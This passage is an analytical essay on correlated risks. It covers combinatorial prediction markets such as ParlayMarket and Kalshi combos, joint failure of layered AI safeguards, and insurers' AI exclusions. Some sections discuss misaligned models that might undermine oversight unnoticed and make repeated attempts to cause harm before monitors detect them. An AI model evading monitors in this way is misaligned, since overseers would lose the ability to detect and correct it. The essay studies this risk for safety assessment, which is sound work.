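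After each step, the program uses internal bookkeeping entries to update the price of every related contract. A bet on one combination can therefore change the price of another that nobody has traded. Dealers working separately have no shared set of prices to update.

### The simulation and the basketball replay

Rana and colleagues simulated four to nine events whose hidden scores had a correlation of 0.3, as in the Gaussian copula. In each round, a well-informed trader bet on a randomly chosen single event or combination. ParlayMarket lost less to these traders than any method except an "oracle" that knew the true joint distribution. With nine events, a separate market for every contract lost about 2.24 per round, a method given the true probabilities of all pairs lost 0.66, and one given the true copula lost 0.93. (The paper is unclear about whether these are losses per contract or in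 total, so the ranking is more informative than the ratios.)

The method that used the true copula did surprisingly badly on data generated from that copula, probably because the scores changed over time and the method could not update its prices after trades. Part of ParlayMarket's advantage may therefore have come from keeping up with news rather than from modeling dependence.

When traders could bet only on single events, the ranking reversed. ParlayMarket's loss reached about 0.18 per round, the worst of the methods apart from the oracle, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the others. Single bets gave it little information about how events were linked. Rana and colleagues blame the loss on mispriced combinations, but nobody could trade combinations in this test, so the explanation is incomplete. The broader point is still convincing, because bets on individual events can't reveal how those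 events depend on one another.

A further test replayed real trades from Kalshi's markets on professional basketball games played on 7 March 2026. The data covered six games, 732 single-event markets and 5,918 listed combos of two to ten legs, with 5,436 completed combo trades. In one version, ParlayMarket acted as an additional dealer, and in the other it took over the whole market. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by its variability.

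| Who sets the price | Trades | Profit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's actual dealers | 5,436 | $244,191 | 0.72 |
| ParlayMarket as a dealer | 3,973 | $113,985 | 1.00 |
| ParlayMarket as the whole market | 5,436 | $158,578 | 0.71 |

As a dealer, ParlayMarket earned steadier returns but made less than half as much money. The steadiness is hard to judge because the Sharpe ratios come from only five hourly returns on a single night. The replay assumes that customers would have accepted any price up to the one they paid, and it leaves out requests that never led to a trade. It also measures profit, which a dealer can earn with a wide margin and mediocre probabilities. The results table has no row for a dealer that multiplies the single prices, so the replay can't show that learning the links between events helped.

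### Where the exponential losses come from

Rana and colleagues argue that the operator of a market for all combinations would normally face losses that grow exponentially with the number of events, and that ParlayMarket reduces this to quadratic growth. But Hanson's market for the full joint distribution has a maximum loss of $bM\ln 2$ for *M* yes-or-no events, which grows only linearly with *M*.

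The calculations differ because the exponential figure applies if every combination has its own market and subsidy. Ten events have 1,023 combinations of one or more legs. With *b* at $100, the combined maximum loss of these separate markets is about $71,000, compared with $693 for Hanson's single market.

The separate markets do not buy more generous trading terms for the extra money. In Hanson's joint market, buying *s* contracts on any event with price *p* costs

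$$b\ln\big(1-p+p\,e^{s/b}\big),$$

which is exactly what it costs in a separate two-outcome market with the same *b*. Every combination is therefore just as easy to trade in the single market.

The quadratic figure comes from treating each pair of events as a separate thing to learn. Rana and colleagues argue that any market maker in their class must lose an amount proportional to *b* on each pair whose correlation is unknown, but this can't be true of Hanson's market. Losing even $20 on each of the 45 pairs among ten events would total $900, more than that market can lose. What traders reveal about one pair also limits the possible correlations of the others. Learning how events are linked therefore doesn't require losses that grow quadratically.

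ParlayMarket's loss also has no fixed upper limit. Because it keeps adjusting its prices in steps of the same size, they never fully settle, and traders profit from the remaining errors. In the simulation, its total loss was about 0.15 per round regardless of the number of events, so twice as much trading would roughly double the accumulated loss. Making the steps smaller over time would slow the loss's growth, whereas Hanson's limit holds for any number of trades.

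Computation is the real obstacle to Hanson's design, and ParlayMarket helps with it. For thirty events, it stores 465 numbers instead of more than a billion. However, adding up the outcome patterns to get a price is still slow, and the basketball replay, with 73 to 135 contracts per game, had to use an approximation. Hanson's earlier concern that traders might exploit errors in approximate prices therefore applies here too.

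### Could these markets price joint AI risks?

Kalshi has tried to offer combination contracts beyond sport. In a filing dated 24 November 2025, it notified the CFTC of contracts on combinations of political and economic outcomes (Kalshi, 2025). According to InGame, one such contract could pay out if the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and inflation then rose above 3%. A contract on two AI developments would be similar in form but much harder to price.

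Dealers would probably not want to quote a price for a bet on joint AI risks over several years. They can use thousands of past games to estimate how a quarterback's passing affects his team's chances, but they have no comparable record of AI incidents. Kalshi warns customers in *Combos* that long combinations, quiet markets and bets made well before an event may get no quote. A bet on joint AI risks would have all three problems.

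Even where quotes exist, wide spreads can make them nearly useless for measuring dependence. The implied probability of B given A is the price of a bet on both divided by the price of a bet on A. Suppose the bet on both costs about 10 cents and the bet on A about 20, with the average spreads that Rana and colleagues found. The probability of B given A could then be anywhere from 18% to 91%.

Combo prices for rare events can also stay wrong, even though Kalshi allows prices as low as a hundredth of a cent, which represents a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose a joint risk has a 0.1% chance of happening within five years and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, buying the contract is worthwhile only below about 0.08 cents, and selling it only above about 18 cents. Traders have no financial reason to correct a price between those two.

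ParlayMarket could also misprice dependence among three or more events. In the example of three safeguards that sometimes face the same disguise, a pairwise model with the correct single and pair probabilities gives triple failure a 2.1% chance, close to the true 2.6%. But in the earlier example where two safeguards never fail without the third, every pair looks independent, so the model gives triple failure a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%. Bets on triple failure would reveal the error, but correcting it would make some of the model's single or pair prices wrong.

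A contract on an outright catastrophe has a more basic flaw. The winner may be dead, the exchange may have closed, or money may have lost most of its value. If the true chance is *p* and a dollar after the catastrophe is worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar otherwise, a buyer breaks even, ignoring interest, at a price of

$$\frac{pv}{pv+1-p}.$$

With *p* at 5% and *v* at 0.2, the contract is worth about 1 cent to the buyer. If *v* is zero, it is worth nothing to the buyer, however likely the catastrophe is. This especially affects joint contracts, because they pay only when several things have gone wrong at once.

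Someone also has to decide whether each event happened. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a digital token, and its format can't always accommodate the actual result. Saguillo and colleagues mention a market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, where the organizers declared two winners but the system could accept only one. People would probably argue more about whether an AI system had "caused" an accident, and a combination needs a ruling on every leg. Legal limits could also matter. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the CFTC has proposed a 90-day review for individual contracts that may involve terrorism or war, among other subjects.

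Even if these difficulties disappeared and a market gave perfect conditional probabilities, those probabilities wouldn't show whether a policy works. For example, a law might cut the chance of a serious AI accident by 40% in all circumstances, but politicians might mostly pass it after alarming warning signs.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
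|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 20% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| No warning signs | 80% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Market's conditional price | | | 22% | 6% |

The law reduces the risk whether or not the warnings have appeared, yet the market prices are correct in implying a 22% chance of an accident if the law passes and 6% if it doesn't, because the law is more likely to pass when the warnings have appeared. An insurer deciding how much money to hold could use those prices as they stand, but a legislator who took the difference between them as the effect of the law would wrongly vote against it.

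Markets are better suited to smaller AI events that will be settled within months, such as whether two named companies will both report a serious security breach by a given date. Winners could spend their money, and the results would come soon enough to check the prices' accuracy. A research funder could also sponsor Hanson's market maker so that traders wouldn't have to wait for a dealer. The funder's maximum loss on ten such events would be small, but such small stakes might not persuade many people to think hard about the answers.

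## Putting dependence into AI risk assessments and insurance, 2024 to 2026

AI developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and insurers have to decide whether to cover the companies that use it, without waiting for a market to price joint failures. They can include dependence in these decisions in several reasonable ways, but each needs evidence that is hard to get or leaves a wide range of answers.

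### How one developer combines its evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out when the company would strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and in October 2024 it added a plan to stop people from using its models to cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons. The plan had four layers, "each designed to catch potential misuse that might pass through previous barriers": controls on who gets access, filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching successful attacks.

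The plan doesn't discuss how often the layers might fail together, although parts of the design would make some layers depend on others. In one possible version of the monitoring, a small model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. If the small model misses an attack, the stronger one never checks it, so the pair catches no more attacks than the small model would alone. The filters also learn from attacks found by the monitoring and outside testers, so they can't learn from an attack that both miss.

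Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and his colleagues wrote in its November update that developers were combining safeguards "to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures". The 2026 edition compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Every slice has holes, but another slice can cover them if its own holes are in different places. Safeguards can therefore make up for one another's weaknesses only if those weaknesses differ, and Dung and Mai doubt that they do for several popular safety techniques.

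Some developers also write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) warns that simple ways of combining the probabilities in a safety case often assume that the arguments are independent. Whether this makes the system look too safe depends on the structure of the case. If the case needs ten claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, independence gives a 60% chance that all ten are true, but with dependence the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Positive dependence between the claims would raise it above 60%. If either of two arguments would be enough and each has a 90% chance of being right, independence gives a 99% chance that at least one is right, but a shared mistake could lower that to 90%.

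Anthropic's risk assessments have become more explicit about how a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards combine. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) weighed all three for Claude Opus 4 and rated the risk from misaligned autonomous actions verbally, as "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic said its new risk reports would go beyond its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, by covering security and safeguards as well as the models' abilities.

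The August 2026 report introduced a formula, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic separated known misalignment from two unknown kinds, one affecting most of a model's behaviour and one appearing only in certain situations. For each kind, the formula multiplies its likelihood, the harm it would do, and the chance that the safeguards fail against it.

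Much of the argument relies on one claim, that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If that claim is false, the fact that nobody has found severe hidden misalignment is not reassuring, and neither is the expectation that monitoring would probably catch any that appeared.

A made-up example shows how much dependence could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that models can hide from oversight. If they can, there is a 20% chance of severe misalignment and an 80% chance that the safeguards would miss it. If they can't, the figures are 1% and 10%. The overall chances are then 1.95% for misalignment and 13.5% for safeguard failure. Multiplying these gives about 0.26%, but the true chance of both is 0.90%, more than three times as high.

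Multiplying is still valid if the safeguard figure already assumes the misalignment exists. Anthropic seems to have partly done this, since it was less confident that its safeguards would stop unknown, widespread misalignment than other kinds.

Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts to cause harm, giving monitors several chances to notice. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of detecting each attempt, they have a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten. But if they can detect every attempt by 30% of misaligned models and none by the rest, their chance of detecting a misaligned model is 30% whether it makes one attempt or ten.

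### Five answers for two safeguards

Suppose a filter fails on 5% of harmful requests and a monitor fails on 10%. Harm requires both to fail on the same request.

| Method | What experts or tests must supply | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | The two failure rates | 0.5% |
| Ask a conditional question | The filter's failure rate, and how often the monitor fails when the filter has failed (here 40%) | 2% |
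| Build a Bayesian network | How common a shared cause is, and how often each safeguard fails with and without it | 1.9% |
| Assume a shared failure | The two failure rates, and the chance of an event that disables both (here 1%) | 1.4% |
| Assume nothing about dependence | The two failure rates | 0% to 5% |

The three middle answers use invented inputs, so their closeness isn't evidence that the methods usually agree. Multiplying the rates uses the same evidence as the bounds but gives an answer one-tenth of the worst case.

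### Asking conditional questions

Testers can measure the 40% by running the monitor on requests that got past the filter. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, about 50 will get past the filter. If the monitor misses 20 of those, the 95% interval for its conditional failure rate runs from about 28% to 54%. Taking the filter's 5% as given, both safeguards fail on 1.4% to 2.7% of harmful requests, a range narrow enough to rule out independence.

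This adds little work if the developer is already testing both safeguards. But the testers have to try the same requests on both and record each result, because two separate failure rates don't show how often both safeguards fail on the same request. The result applies only to attacks like the ones they tried.

Where tests are impossible, experts can estimate how often one safeguard misses what another has missed. Asking for this estimate in both directions checks whether their answers are consistent. If a filter misses 5% of cases and a monitor misses 10%, an expert who thinks the monitor misses 40% of what the filter misses must also think the filter misses 20% of what the monitor misses, since both imply that the two safeguards miss the same 2% of cases.

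Forecasters have tried similar questions on much larger risks. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build trees of questions whose answers would be informative about a bigger one. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers forecasters some of the study's results. The main question is whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Each of four earlier indicators also has a conditional pair, in which forecasters estimate the chance of the catastrophe if the indicator happens and if it doesn't.

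These answers have to fit together. If a forecaster gives an indicator a 30% chance, and the catastrophe a 4% chance with it and 0.5% without it, the catastrophe must have an overall chance of

$$0.3 \times 4\% + 0.7 \times 0.5\% = 1.55\%.$$

A forecaster who separately says 5% should revise something.

A full joint distribution for five events needs 31 numbers, and the separate forecasts and conditional pairs provide only nine. They link each indicator to the catastrophe but don't show how the indicators relate to one another. Only one forecast in each conditional pair can ever be scored, because the other's condition won't be met, and a "no" on the main question can't be confirmed until 2100. Like conditional market prices, the forecasts also don't show that preventing an indicator would reduce the risk.

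People may also disagree about which questions belong in the tree. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most informative questions for people worried about AI mostly concerned alignment research, while those for sceptics concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's structure and filling in one's own probabilities. That would help show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about how the events depend on each other.

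### Building a network of causes

A Bayesian network can explain why the monitor tends to fail when the filter does. Suppose that skilled attackers send 10% of harmful requests. The filter fails on 32% of their requests and 2% of everyone else's, and the monitor fails on 55% and 5%. These figures reproduce the overall rates of 5% and 10%. If the failures are otherwise independent, both safeguards fail with probability

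$$0.1 \times 0.32 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 1.9\%.$$

The extra numbers make it possible to update the estimate when conditions change. If skilled attackers start sending 30% of the requests, the same network gives 5.4%, which can't be worked out from the conditional rate of 40% alone.

The nonprofit SaferAI has built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) break each kind into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. They ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. They also link the estimates to an AI system's scores on hacking tests, which captures some of the dependence between steps because better AI helps with many of them.

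To combine opinions, they draw a complete set of answers from one expert at a time. This avoids the problem in Bates's survey, where mixing different people's answers broke up consistent views of the risk.

The networks still make some independence assumptions, such as treating two alternative techniques for breaking in as independent. Two techniques that each work 30% of the time then give a 51% chance of entry. If both work only against badly defended targets, the chance could be as low as 30%, so the assumption can overstate the risk in this case.

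SaferAI's method can also understate risk because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't model the link between attackers' chance of success and how many attackers try. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 attacks a year with a 1% success rate or 1,000 with a 10% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate gives about 30 successful attacks a year, but the correct average is about 50.

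The main obstacle is the amount of expert time required. One model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses needed 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight models, it used Claude to simulate experts. The researchers could compare the two groups on the ransomware model, where the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times larger than the simulated experts did. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

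In a small test of the review process, a cybersecurity expert received twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging evidence that reviewers can catch errors in single probabilities, but a missing link between two steps would be harder to notice than a wrong number.

These networks also leave out AI developers' safeguards because they assume attackers have full use of the AI. A safeguard factor would be easy to add, but estimating it would require knowing how often the filter and monitor fail together. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks in this field, so the approach is spreading.

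### Supposing that everything failed at once

It is often easier to imagine an event that disables both safeguards than to estimate a correlation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives such events a separate term. If a shared event defeats both barriers with probability $q_{cc}$, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

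$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_{cc} + (1-q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2.$$

If the shared event has a 1% chance, the filter and monitor must fail on about 4% and 9% of the remaining requests to keep their overall failure rates at 5% and 10%. Both then fail together on about 1.4% of requests, and the shared event accounts for almost three-quarters of those failures. The beta-factor method for pumps uses a similar calculation, based on the share of failures that units have in common.

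The event can be an ordinary mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check their own systems. A test of how well a filter works doesn't measure how often someone forgets to switch it on, and one configuration mistake could switch off several filters at once.

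A scenario can be useful even without a probability. Developers can use it to ask how soon they would notice that both safeguards were off, and how much harm someone could do before then. But somebody has to think of the right event first, and a scenario without a probability can justify almost any precaution.

### Making no assumption about dependence

The Fréchet bounds take the least work of the options. They put the chance that both safeguards fail between 0% and 5%, whatever the reason for the failures. If experts agree only that the monitor is at least as likely to fail when the filter has failed as it is overall, the range narrows to 0.5% to 5%.

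In the worst case, backups add no protection. The filter alone would let through 5% of harmful requests, and adding the monitor leaves the upper bound at 5%. Ten more monitors that each fail 10% of the time wouldn't lower it either. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would give developers no reason to add safeguards that probably help a great deal.

The bounds still assume that the separate rates are right and describe the same mix of requests. If the developer measured the filter on clumsy attacks and the monitor on clever ones, or if attackers later find a better disguise, both can fail together on more than 5% of requests. Murray and colleagues note that working with ranges of probability can also take a lot of computing in bigger models.

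### Why insurers care which claims arrive together

Insurers face the same problem, but with clients instead of safeguards. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim each year. It expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will see more than about 130 only once in a thousand years.

Now suppose half of each client's risk comes from a fault in an AI model that they all use, and the fault occurs one year in 200. The insurer still expects an average of 100 claims a year, but it would receive about 50 in an ordinary year and 10,000, costing $10 billion, in a year when the fault occurs. There is a 95% chance that ten years of records would include no such year, in which case claims would look half as common as they are.

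In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, according to the Financial Times as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

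Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon gave the clearest statement of the fear of correlated losses. According to The Decoder, he said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more linked claims. AIG instead told regulators in Illinois that generative AI was a broad and far-reaching technology and that the company expected more claims from it. The lawsuits insurers cited were individual cases rather than linked claims. Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated summary, and a court made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

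Not knowing how often single claims will occur, or how much they will cost, is a more manageable problem. An insurer that is unsure whether each client's risk is 1% or 3% can charge more at first and learn from the claims. With 10,000 independent clients, one year would be enough to distinguish 100 claims from 300. (The two problems overlap a little, because an insurer that underestimates the risk underprices every policy at once.)

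The breadth of the exclusions suggests that insurers worry about individual losses as well as correlated ones. If correlation were the only concern, an insurer could cap its total payout for any one model failure and still cover a single chatbot's mistake. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes most of the exclusions as nearly absolute in scope, although not yet standard.

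AI exclusions kept spreading in 2026. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported growing interest, and by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Many policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputes over several kinds of cover. An insurer with silent policies may also have more correlated risk than it realizes, since one model failure could produce claims on both its cyber and liability policies.

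John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that blanket AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in keeping it available.

Start-ups have also started selling AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, while established insurers have begun to cap AI losses in cyber policies. A cap on each policy reduces an insurer's losses in its worst year, but thousands of clients could still claim in that year. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, said in Hinton's (2026) *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that insurers were excluding AI risks from policies faster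 than they were adding cover for them.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* sensibly proposes separate remedies for the two problems. For catastrophic, correlated losses, it recommends federal support modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that arranged layers of cover for nuclear accidents. It also recommends licensed independent auditors and better standards for assessing risk, to reduce uncertainty about individual clients. Auditing clients one at a time would do little about a fault in a model they all share, and could increase the danger if it led them all to choose the same approved model.

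### Made-up correlations and hidden zeros

Many risk analysts would rather leave dependence out than invent a number for it. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors, which make 45 pairs. Estimating a correlation for every pair at each of five levels of AI ability would add 225 questions to the 50 that each expert already answers. The answers would mostly be guesses, which can make a model look more scientific than it is. The rating agencies had little evidence for the correlation of 0.3 they used for mortgage securities, but banks built many CDOs around it.

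But leaving dependence out and multiplying the failure rates also assumes a specific correlation, which is zero. For the filter and monitor, that means assuming the monitor fails on exactly 10% of the requests that get past the filter. Nobody measured that either, and zero is probably too low for two safeguards that face the same attackers.

The reply is right, but an analyst with no data on joint failures has no more reason to choose 40% than 30%. It is more honest to give the range and then work out how much dependence it would take to change the decision. If the developer will accept harm on at most 1% of harmful requests, the monitor can fail on no more than 20% of what the filter misses. Experts who can't choose between 30% and 50% might still agree that the rate is above 20%, which would be enough to reject the system. If the limit were 5%, dependence wouldn't matter, because the system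 would pass even if the monitor failed on everything the filter missed.
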